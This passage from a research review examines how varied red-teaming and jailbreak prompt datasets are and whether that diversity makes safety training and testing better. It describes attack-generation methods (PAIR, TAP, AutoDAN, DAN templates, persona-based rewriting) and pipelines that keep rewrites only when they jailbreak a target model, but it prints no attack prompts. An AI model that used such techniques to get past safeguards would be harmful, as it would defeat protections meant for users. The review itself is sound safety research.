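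Filters still do much worse on some unfamiliar collections. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a test based on the moderation needs of the gaming platform Roblox. Some existing filters had F1 scores below 30 on this test, though Roblox's categories are unusually detailed, so differences in labelling may again explain much of the poor performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters' results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. One version of the Qwen filter dropped from 91.0% correct on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while a filter from IBM's Granite family lost only 6.5 percentage points.

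The contrast between those two filters suggests that poor transfer depends on the filter as well as on the distance between the datasets. The researchers also wrote the new prompts to be less explicit than the public ones, so the drop is better evidence of how the filters handle harder prompts than of how they would perform on real traffic. A cleaner test would be to relabel a random sample of traffic and the training set under one policy, then retrain the filter. If the filter still failed, differences in labelling could not be the reason.

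## Log-derived, crowd-written and generated sets compared

Few researchers have applied the same measure to prompts from chat logs, recruited writers and language models. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* offers the most direct comparison, reporting many more jailbreak tactics in chat logs than in any other source. The difference is smaller but still present after a check for sample size. However, the log prompts had also been selected with a filter that favoured prompts containing tactics.

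### Counting tactics

The WildTeaming researchers read about 200 prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it, which it either matched to the list or defined itself. The researchers merged tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings, and counted the distinct clusters that remained:

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct clusters | Clusters per prompt |
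|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| WildChat alone | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 | 0.43 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M alone | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 | 0.32 |
| DAN | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 0.77 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 0.13 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 2.07 | 84 | 0.17 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 0.30 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public release of crowdworkers' conversations, including the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. DAN is a collection of templates written by people. PAIR, TAP and PAP are methods that use a language model to rewrite plain requests. Papers differ on the origin of Safe-RLHF. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its prompts as generated from examples, while *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it manually curated.

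The totals aren't comparable, because the log sample is about 34 times as large as the one from HH-RLHF. Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't solve this, since each additional prompt is less likely to contain a new tactic. WildChat has 0.43 clusters per prompt, but the 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M add only 1,785 more clusters, or 0.23 per prompt. DAN, with 666 prompts, has a much higher ratio than the logs.

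Rarefaction would give a fair comparison by averaging over random subsets of equal size. It requires knowing which clusters each prompt contains, but the totals are enough for a lower limit. A rarefaction curve gets flatter as the sample grows, so a random 3% of the prompts must contain, on average, at least 3% of the clusters. This gives the following limits for both logs together:

| Comparison set | Prompts | Clusters in that set | Least expected from as many log prompts |
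|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 66 | 169 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 84 | 169 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 134 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 134 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 135 |
| DAN | 666 | 510 | 225 |

Sample size therefore can't explain the logs' lead over HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, assuming the clusters would stay the same in a smaller sample. The comparison with TAP, PAIR and DAN is still unsettled. The logs' true averages are probably well above these minimums, because common tactics turn up early, but the totals don't show by how much. WildChat alone would have at least 174 clusters in 400 prompts, more than any of the three generation methods.

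The logs' lead over HH-RLHF may exist only because each log prompt contains more tactics. The 500 HH-RLHF prompts contain 884 mentions of tactics, which fall into 66 clusters. By the same reasoning, 884 mentions drawn at random from the logs would include at least 48 clusters. That minimum is below 66, so either source could have more varied tactics for the same number of mentions.

### The filter behind the log prompts

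The log prompts are also not a random sample of harmful requests. The WildTeaming researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model and kept those that drew a harmful answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard. This left fewer than 1% of the conversations in either log. Because the filtering was meant to remove plain requests, it is unsurprising that the remaining prompts contain many tactics. The paper doesn't describe filtering the other sets this way.

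Wu and colleagues provide a partial check. They labelled tactics with the WildTeaming method, but their only criterion for selecting WildChat conversations was that they contained harmful instructions. They report the share of prompts in each dataset that use each of ten common tactics. These shares sum to an average of 1.25 of these tactics per prompt for WildChat and 0.92 for HH-RLHF, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio between the same two sources was 3.9 in the WildTeaming counts.

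Safe-RLHF had more of these tactics per prompt (1.62) than WildChat. This suggests that much of the gap in tactics per prompt came from the filter. It doesn't refute the WildTeaming result, because the ten common tactics leave out the rare ones, where logs may be strongest.

The list of 35 tactics may have widened the gap. It came entirely from log prompts, so GPT-4 may have identified tactics from logs more readily than tactics that crowdworkers use. GPT-4 could also define new tactics, which limits this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

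A proper rarefied comparison would apply the same filter to every source, or none, and take the starting list of tactics from all of them. It would then draw many random samples of, say, 398 prompts from each source and average the number of clusters across the samples. Repeating this with equal numbers of tactic mentions would show whether the tactics in logs are more varied or only more numerous.

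### One set of measures for all three sources

Wu and colleagues also come closest to comparing all three sources on the same measures. They compared their own generated dataset, TRIDENT-Core, with six existing ones, using GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts into 100 categories of malicious intent. The table gives the reported entropies converted from bits to effective numbers. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

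| Dataset | Source | Self-BLEU | Type-token ratio | Effective number of intents | Common tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Log | 0.04 | 0.12 | 47 | 1.25 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd | 0.04 | 0.13 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Safe-RLHF | Disputed | 0.06 | 0.11 | 38 | 1.62 |
| AttaQ | Mostly generated | 0.08 | 0.08 | 34 | 1.81 |
| AART | Generated | 0.13 | 0.09 | 37 | 1.45 |
| WildJailbreak | Generated | 0.05 | 0.15 | 45 | 2.78 |
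| TRIDENT-Core | Generated | 0.04 | 0.18 | 74 | Not measured |

The log-derived and crowd-written sets are almost indistinguishable in wording and in balance across intents. The generated sets range from the most repetitive, AART, to the most varied, TRIDENT-Core, so a dataset's diversity is hard to predict from the fact that a language model wrote it.

Set size probably doesn't distort these results, because the variances of the category counts, which the paper reports with the entropies, are consistent with samples of about 3,000 prompts from each dataset. Length is a problem for WildJailbreak, whose prompts average 24 tokens here, compared with 52 to 63 for the others. Its adversarial prompts are much longer than that, so nearly all of its prompts in this comparison must be direct requests. Being short probably raises their type-token ratio.

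TRIDENT-Core's high scores partly reflect how its designers built it. They started with 14 domains of harm and had a language model invent scenarios in each, characters for the scenarios, and further characters connected to those. The model then wrote requests in the role of each character. Finally, the designers used BLEU to find and remove requests worded too similarly to earlier ones, and this filtering also lowers Self-BLEU.

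The evidence for balance across intents is stronger, because TRIDENT-Core remained the most evenly spread dataset when the researchers reclassified the prompts under two other taxonomies. But it was designed to be evenly spread, and an even spread doesn't make its prompts more like real requests.

The paper also reports cluster inertia. AART, despite its repetitive wording, scores 41, higher than WildChat (36) and HH-RLHF (33). Wu and colleagues list inertia among their wording scores, so it is unclear how much this result reflects differences in meaning.

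### People and models writing for the same categories

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model prompts more directly, using seven harm categories. Experienced red-teamers (people who test models by trying to provoke unsafe answers) wrote one set, and two language models wrote the others after seeing examples from it. The comparison also included prompts from Multi-Jail, a public dataset taken mostly from Anthropic's crowd-written attacks. Because the sets differed in size, the researchers scored random groups of ten prompts from one category at a time, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results over the categories.

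| Set | Prompts | Mean cosine distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced red-teamers | 117 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Multi-Jail | 178 | 0.79 | 4.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 490 | 0.77 | 3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 700 | 0.74 | 3.45 |

Self-BLEU here apparently runs from 0 to 100. The red-teamers' prompts were the most varied on both measures. However, the largest difference in wording was between the two sets written by people, so who the writers are and how organisers select their prompts may matter more than whether the writer is a person or a model. All the scores are averages within categories, so they don't measure the range of harms each set covers.

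The red-teamers had fewer than ten prompts in three of the seven categories, so any group of ten there would have had to repeat prompts. If the researchers used smaller groups instead, this could have lowered the red-teamers' Self-BLEU. Mean cosine distance is the safer comparison because group size doesn't systematically change it.

The models were also imitating the red-teamers they were compared with. Each run gave the model five of the red-teamers' prompts from a single category, and the privacy category had only six to choose from. Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that the examples strongly influenced how varied the output was and what topics it covered. A model given a wider choice of examples, or none, might do better or worse. A model's prompts could also differ from people's more in style than in meaning, as the human and model essays compared earlier did.

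Crowd-written data can contain a lot of repetition too. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates from two datasets it classes as human-written, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. This left 6,427 of 42,537 HH-RLHF prompts (15%), compared with 72% of Aegis 2.0 prompts. Part of the HH-RLHF loss may come from overlap with Aegis 2.0, which includes HH-RLHF prompts, or from conversations that share an opening message. Still, the original count greatly overstates how many different requests HH-RLHF adds.

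### How much the method of generation matters

Different generation methods can produce very different prompts from the same requests. The *WILDTEAMING at Scale* experiments applied several methods to 159 HarmBench requests and compared the prompts that drew harmful answers. These are the ranges for four openly available target models:

| Method | Distinct tactic clusters | Average similarity between prompts |
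|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming, which uses tactics from logs | 52–61 | 0.53 |
| PAIR, which revises its prompts repeatedly | 27–30 | 0.53–0.54 |
| AutoDAN, which starts from human-written templates | 36–40 | 0.95–0.97 |

AutoDAN's prompts contained more tactics than PAIR's, although the embeddings of AutoDAN's prompts were nearly identical to one another. A few long templates can contain many tactics and produce hundreds of similar prompts. WildTeaming had about twice as many clusters as PAIR with almost the same average similarity, so the embedding score didn't reflect the difference in tactics. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that using embedding distance to encourage variety doesn't necessarily produce more attack styles or risk categories.

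Many generators assign the model a persona, a description of an invented person to write as. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 harmful comments from each of three models. Each persona combined a background and interests with one of six strategies for provoking people. The comments were replies to Reddit threads, so the results may not carry over to chatbot prompts.

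| Model | Self-BLEU, without and with personas | Category entropy, without and with | Different words, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.88, 1.70 | 2.25, 2.70 | 4,044, 6,776 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 1.75, 1.21 | 2.60, 2.77 | 4,394, 6,890 |
| GPT-4o | 2.26, 1.52 | 2.49, 2.77 | 4,707, 6,902 |

Personas improved all three measures for every model. Llama's rise in entropy corresponds to a 36% increase in the effective number of categories if the logarithms are base 2, or 57% if they are natural. Some of this increase comes from the study's design, because the researchers distributed the six strategies across the personas. A model told to use a different strategy each time should produce a more even spread of harms, even if the rest of the persona has no effect.

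Fewer refusals can also look like greater diversity. In a second experiment, which used four types of abuse in place of the six strategies, GPT-4o often refused to write anything harmful without a persona. Its output without personas contained only 152 different words, compared with 2,152 with them. But the type-token ratio was 0.37 without personas and 0.06 with them, so the baseline looks far more varied on that measure. Dividing 152 by the ratio gives a total of only about 414 words for the baseline. Anyone comparing generators should report refusals and the amount of usable text alongside diversity scores.

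Lee and colleagues also compared their comments with eight existing datasets, most of them written by people. The generated comments had a mean cosine distance of 0.920, while the existing datasets ranged from 0.599 to 0.932. The top of that range is the more relevant comparison because some of the datasets cover a narrow subject, such as hate speech about COVID-19. The replies to Reddit threads also got some of their variety from the threads, which covered many subjects.

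Personas don't always make generated text more diverse. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) tested them on search queries for online shops. In most of the configurations without instructions about syntax, adding a persona changed distinct-2 by at most 0.003. Instructions about syntax raised diversity much more. Shopping queries are short and leave little room for personality, so the results might be different for harmful requests. A developer who mainly wants varied phrasing could try asking for it directly before creating thousands of personas.

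### When personas replace a grid

A grid of harms and styles can keep generated prompts from becoming too similar. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested personas with and without such a grid. They had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite up to 150 HarmBench prompts and tried the results on six target models. Their baseline, RainbowPlus, guides the rewriting with a grid like the one in *Rainbow Teaming*. They scored diversity as 1 minus a version of Self-BLEU that counts only single words.

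| Method | Average for six targets | Target GPT-4o | Target Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid alone | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Grid and expert personas | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Grid and ordinary-user personas | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Expert personas alone | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary-user personas alone | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

A model wrote these personas to suit each prompt. They raised average diversity when used with the grid, but without it the results depended heavily on the target model. For Qwen2.5-72B, ordinary-user personas produced prompts that shared about 90% of their words, and Deng and colleagues report that these prompts had converged close to the original HarmBench prompts.

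Model size doesn't explain this collapse, although the paper describes it as a problem with larger models. Personas alone worked well against GPT-4o, which the paper also counts as large. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts in every case, so the size of the writing model can't be the cause either. The collapse may have come from how the search responded to Qwen's answers, or from chance, since the paper gives only one diversity score for each method and target.

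The table for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the smaller targets, also gives a diversity of 0.09 for ordinary-user personas alone. This is probably an error, because the published average of 0.535 requires a Flash score of 0.64, the same as with the grid. Another measure, which compares how each successful prompt differs from its original, did fall sharply for Qwen2.5-72B and both Gemini models. But most of the other numbers in the two Gemini rows are identical to those for personas with the grid, so the Gemini results need checking.

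An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), shows the risk of testing only one target, in this case GPT-4o. Personas alone scored 0.63 and 0.66, slightly above the grid's 0.61, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that personas were enough to maintain diversity. The later version tested more targets and overturned that conclusion.

The 2026 paper also reports a study in which eleven industry practitioners wrote personas and used them to create prompts. Those writing in the first person were more reluctant than those writing about somebody else to make the content more harmful. One explained that writing "I" felt too close. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but organisers of crowd-written sets who ask people to write as themselves may collect milder requests than those who ask them to write as an invented character.

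### Closer to a curated set, or more varied

Training a generator to produce varied attacks can move its prompts away from existing data. Zhao and colleagues studied this with DiveR-CT, a method that trains a small language model to write prompts that draw unsafe answers and differ from its earlier prompts. They compared the output with the harmful prompts in Safe-RLHF, using BLEU and a measure of overlap in n-gram frequencies:

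| Method | Prompts that drew unsafe answers | BLEU with Safe-RLHF | Two-word overlap with Safe-RLHF | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without special training | 0.1% | 0.170 | 0.106 | 0.06 |
| Training only for unsafe answers | 88.5% | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| DiveR-CT, high target for unsafe answers | 86.9% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| DiveR-CT, medium target | 68.6% | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.34 |

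DiveR-CT's prompts were closer to Safe-RLHF than those from the other trained generators at similar rates of unsafe answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the prompts are more like those that experts write. But prompts sampled without special training were the closest of all, even though almost none drew an unsafe answer. The researchers set that result aside because of the low success rate, which is reasonable when comparing attack methods but not when measuring resemblance.

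These scores can't establish that the prompts resemble human writing, partly because of the disagreement about where Safe-RLHF came from. Overlap in wording could also come from common ways of starting a question. The comparison lacks a baseline, such as the overlap between two random halves of Safe-RLHF. The generator was based on GPT-2, which is very old, so the scores may not apply to current models.

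DiveR-CT's Distinct-2 score was more than five times that of sampling without special training. Among these generators, those with more varied wording produced prompts less similar to the reference set. The lower similarity may matter less to a developer who wants to discover new failures than to one who wants to imitate a particular collection.

### Datasets with mixed origins

Many datasets, like WildJailbreak with its log-derived tactics, don't fit a single source category. *ExpGuard* groups Aegis 2.0 with human-written data but lists AART, a generated set, among Aegis 2.0's sources. Comparing datasets by name can therefore count some of the same material as both human-written and generated.

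WildGuardMix could support a better comparison because its training portion draws on four sources: generated direct requests, generated adversarial prompts, real conversations and existing data written by annotators. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that this portion has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are standalone prompts and 37,976 are prompts with responses. Bennion and colleagues treated the whole dataset as one source when they compared clusters, so their results can't show how the four sources differ.

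Someone who knew each prompt's origin could take equal samples from the four parts, label them under one policy, and score them with the same encoder, keeping direct and adversarial prompts separate. This would remove several problems with the existing evidence. However, the designers chose all four parts to improve coverage and balance, so none would be a random sample of its source.

Filtering also affects what a log-derived set can show. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* selected prompts from existing datasets with OpenAI's moderation filter, then kept those whose answers Llama Guard flagged as harmful. WildTeaming used the same two classifiers. Sets built this way may resemble one another partly because the same classifiers were used to identify harm, even if the prompts came from different services.

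### Evidence by source and measure

None of these studies measures how far each source's prompts are from real harmful traffic. Kaur compared two benchmarks with a chat log but didn't group prompts by source, and DiveR-CT used another safety dataset as its reference. Even log-derived prompts may be far from typical harmful traffic after a filter has removed the plain requests.

The table gives the available evidence but omits Safe-RLHF because its origin is disputed. Most entries rest on one or two datasets, so a difference between columns may reflect those particular datasets rather than how the prompts were sourced.

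| Measure | Log-derived | Crowd-written | Generated | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04–0.13 | Wu and colleagues |
| Meaning (mean distance within harm categories) | No evidence | 0.79 and 0.84 | 0.74 and 0.77 | Singhania and colleagues |
| Categories (effective number out of 100) | 47 | 46 | 34–74 | Wu and colleagues |
| Tactics (distinct clusters) | At least 169 in 500 filtered prompts | 66 in 500 prompts | 118–162 in about 400 prompts | *WILDTEAMING at Scale* |
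| Distance from harmful traffic | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | None |

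## Do higher diversity scores go with safer models and better tests?

Builders of harmful-prompt datasets usually want diversity because they expect it to make models trained on the data safer, or to make tests built from the data reveal more about a model. Training studies support adding missing types of prompt, but give little reason to think that raising a diversity score helps. There is a good statistical argument for variety in tests, but it depends on how a model behaves on related prompts, which can't be determined from the prompts alone.

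### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test the claim about training by fine-tuning copies of the same model on sets that differ in diversity and little else, then comparing the copies on prompts from a source not used in any of the sets. The sets would need to be the same size. Their prompts would also need to be equally difficult, because a model learns little from requests it already refuses, however varied they are.

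The answers paired with the prompts would also have to be equally good, since fine-tuning trains a model to imitate them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes four training sets that pair the same harmful prompts with different answers, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles. Any diversity score computed on the prompts would be identical for all four sets.

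To check whether more diverse tests are better, one would draw many tests of equal size and difficulty but varying diversity from a large pool, then see which best predict how models do on the rest of the pool. Keeping difficulty equal matters because a harder test finds more failures even if it is narrower.

### TRIDENT

TRIDENT is the most direct attempt to show that diversity improves training. Wu and colleagues used six published attack methods to rewrite the 26,311 prompts in TRIDENT-Core, producing a second dataset of 18,773 prompts called TRIDENT-Edge. A rewrite replaced the original only if it jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B, the model they later trained.

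They fine-tuned copies of that model on TRIDENT-Edge and on each of six older datasets, using 3,000 prompts from each. GPT-4o-mini wrote TRIDENT's answers, which decline the request and suggest something constructive. The same pipeline supplied answers for the four older datasets that had none, while HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF kept their own. GPT-4o-mini also rated the harmfulness of the trained models' replies to test prompts from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, which this report calls a failure.

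The original model failed on an average of 38% of prompts across seven test sets. The copy trained on WildJailbreak, the best older dataset, failed on 10%, and the copy trained on TRIDENT-Edge failed on 7%. Training on TRIDENT-Edge therefore led to about 30% fewer failures than training on WildJailbreak, although Wu and colleagues report a 20% improvement.

However, TRIDENT-Edge was the outright winner on three of the seven test sets, and all three favoured it. One consists of its own prompts, and the researchers had rewritten the other two with methods they also used to build TRIDENT-Edge. On each of the other four, at least one older dataset did as well or better.

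One of those four contains prompts from the older datasets, which favours them in turn. That leaves HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a Chinese set called SC-Safety. The table shows average failure rates on these three for every training set whose answers came from the TRIDENT pipeline, so the size of the set and the source of the answers are the same throughout:

| Training set | Self-BLEU | Effective number of intents | Common tactics per prompt | Failures |
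|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core | 0.04 | 74 | Not measured | 13.7% |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 47 | 1.25 | 12.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.05 | 45 | 2.78 | 7.3% |
| AART | 0.13 | 37 | 1.45 | 8.3% |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 34 | 1.81 | 8.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Not measured | Not measured | 2.59 | 6.3% |

This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the scores for wording and intent. TRIDENT-Core has by far the most even spread of intents, yet it produced the least safe model in the table. AART and AttaQ, the two most repetitive sets, produced much safer models. The TRIDENT-Core result comes from a separate experiment, but the original model's failure rates on these three test sets were the same in both experiments, so the numbers are probably comparable. Six training sets are too few to establish that diversity makes models less safe, especially as the published results have no error ranges.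 But the results do suggest that other differences between datasets can easily outweigh diversity.

Tactics look more promising, because the two sets with the most tactics per prompt produced the two safest models. But tactics per prompt measures quantity rather than variety. TRIDENT-Edge also contains rewrites that had already worked against this model, so its advantage may come from targeting the model's weaknesses. However, it did better than WildJailbreak in five of six comparisons on two other models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the model used for filtering.

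### Varying one property at a time

Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to see what difference it makes. These are closer to the ideal experiment. The failure rates here are averages over seven test sets, though the two properties had slightly different lists of tests:

| Property reduced | Narrower training set | Failures, narrower set | Failures, full set |
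|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Same requests in simpler words | 19% | 12% |
| Wording | Prompts with high Self-BLEU | 19% | 12% |
| Tactics | One attack method | 24% | 10% |
| Tactics | Another attack method | 20% | 10% |

Rewording prompts more simply tests the effect of wording better than choosing prompts with high Self-BLEU, which probably also narrows the range of requests. It gives the best evidence that varied wording helps. But simpler prompts may also be easier to refuse, which would make the narrower set less useful for reasons unrelated to variety.

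In the ablation on tactics, the copy of the model trained on the mixed set failed on 3% of prompts rewritten with a single method, while the copy trained only on that method failed on 12%. Training on several tactics may therefore teach something more general than training on any one of them. Harder training prompts could also explain the result, because Wu and colleagues describe filtering the mixed set for successful attacks but don't describe doing so for the single-method sets. The gap was smaller on two collections of attacks from other researchers, where the mixed-set copy failed on 19% and 20% and the others failed on between 24% and 30%.

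One experiment on malicious intent compared training on two of TRIDENT's 14 harm domains with training on all of them, using only prompts of 20 to 50 tokens. The model trained on two domains did somewhat better on those two and worse on the others. This supports covering every harm that matters, but it doesn't show that a more even spread helps once every domain has enough examples.

### Missing types of prompt in WildJailbreak

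*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reported a similar set of ablations in 2024, with much larger gaps. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions together with some or all of WildJailbreak's four types of prompt (direct and adversarial, harmful and benign). *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives these results, in percent:

| Safety data added | Failures on HarmBench (direct) | Failures on DAN (attack templates) | Failures on WildJailbreak (adversarial) | Refusals of benign adversarial prompts |
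|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

The model trained on each partial set failed in a different way. The one trained on direct prompts alone still failed on most adversarial prompts, and the one trained on adversarial prompts alone answered a fifth of HarmBench's direct requests. The model trained without benign examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Dataset size is unlikely to explain these failures. The partial sets were presumably smaller than the full mixture, which had 200,000 safety examples, but in a separate experiment about 60,000 examples of mixed types were enough for satisfactory behaviour more than 95% of the time.

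These results show that including each type of prompt helps, but they don't show that a high diversity score does. The researchers didn't compute scores for the different mixtures, and a worse mixture could have scored higher. For example, removing the benign look-alikes would probably have improved the scores for wording. Doubling the number of harms in the direct-only set would raise its effective number of categories but still leave it with no adversarial prompts. Checking each mixture against a list of required prompt types would reveal both problems.

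The paper credits WildJailbreak's advantage over older public data to its "diversity and comprehensive coverage." A model trained on a mixture of HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN failed on 66.0% of HarmBench prompts, more than a model trained with no safety data. But the researchers also suspect that the answers in the older data contributed to this result. Many came from pairs in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and the better reply could still be poor. Because the experiment changed the prompts and answers together, it can't separate their effects.

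### Correlating scores with results

A few studies have measured how diversity scores correlate with performance after fine-tuning, but on general instructions rather than harmful prompts. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared many sets of 10,000 examples and found that scores based on wording correlated only weakly with performance. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), which also used sets of 10,000, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with performance of any prompt measure, at 0.42, but the length of the answers correlated more strongly, at 0.73. A developer who ignored the answers could credit the prompts for an improvement that came from longer answers.

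Safety studies from 2026 give mixed results. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding randomly chosen safety examples when fine-tuning a model for a particular task, to keep it from becoming less safe, gave highly inconsistent results across safety datasets. The paper hypothesizes that the useful examples are those that supply what the particular model lacks. If so, no score computed from the dataset alone could identify the best training set, because the best set would differ from model to model.

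Guard models pose a similar problem. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. The models caught an average of 39% of these unseen failures when tested. Adding detectors that flag unfamiliar conversations raised the figure to 45%, a bigger improvement than using a guard model 20 times as large. Several of these failures are bad answers to ordinary prompts, so more varied harmful prompts might not help guard models catch them.

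The clearest support for diversity over quantity comes from *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which trains models to refuse while their internal states are being disturbed. It found that a small but diverse selection of disturbances kept the benefit of the complete set. The same experiment is worth trying with prompts, but the result may not carry over, because the selection covered different behaviours caused by the disturbances rather than differences in text.

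### Effective sample size

The statistical argument for diverse tests is that similar prompts provide partly redundant information. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to steal a bicycle, it will probably refuse to explain how to steal a kettle, so the second prompt adds little. The usual correction is:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts and m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, which is a set of prompts built from one template or request. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It is 0 if prompts in the same cluster have outcomes no more alike than those of other prompts, and 1 if the model always passes or fails a whole cluster together.

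*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test is worth about 29% of its nominal size. This table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench:

| Arrangement of 520 prompts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 clusters of 2 | 473 | 347 | 274 |
| 52 clusters of 10 | 274 | 95 | 57 |
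| About 21 clusters of 25 | 153 | 40 | 23 |
| One cluster of 520 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When prompts in the same cluster have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, grouping them in pairs gives about three times the effective sample size of grouping the same number in clusters of 25. Adding more prompts to one cluster soon helps very little, because the cluster's effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows this limit for models that rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

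A diversity score can't replace ρ, which describes the model's results rather than the prompts. A chatbot may well treat toy set B's two requests for a forged sick note the same way, but o3 treated two similar prompts about pyrotechnics differently. The correlation can also differ between models tested on the same prompts, so developers should estimate it from each model's results.

Some measured correlations outside safety are very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which left an effective size of only 127 to 133 questions. The margin of error for a model scoring 75% grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate three leading models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that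 allowing for clusters raised the number of unresolved comparisons between models from four to six out of nine. For one pair, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621.

Clusters are hard to find if a dataset doesn't record its templates. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers them from embeddings and uses the number of clusters as the effective sample size. This assumes a correlation of 1 within every cluster, so it would understate the value of a test on which models often respond differently to similar prompts.

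### When a test finds no failures

Clustering matters most when a developer claims that a model is safe because it passed every prompt. If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, and the prompts are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Putting the effective size of 153 into the same formula gives 1.9%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the formula requires an actual count of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is better. It gives each cluster its own failure rate, and the correlation ρ determines how much these rates differ. For about 21 clusters of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the bound is roughly 1.2%, twice the original figure. If the tested model always passed or failed whole clusters, the bound would be 13%.

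Tests that do find failures also need a suitable way to calculate error ranges. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods for clustered questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced ranges that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tried.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the same clusters of 25 and correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 12,500. A more diverse test could therefore need thousands fewer prompts, provided that the added variety lowers the correlation between results.

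None of this makes a test representative. The upper bound applies to prompts like those in the test, and Kaur points out that extending it to deployment requires an assumption about how the test prompts relate to real requests. A test could have 520 completely independent prompts and still miss the requests on which the model fails.

Finding more failures also doesn't necessarily make a diverse test better. When Wu and colleagues attacked Llama 3.0 8B, TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 27% to 42% for sets of prompts rewritten with a single method. They credit the mixture of tactics, but TRIDENT-Edge's rewrites had already succeeded against a closely related model. Even a real increase in failures might not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence about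 which kind a developer has.

### Removing overlap with the training data

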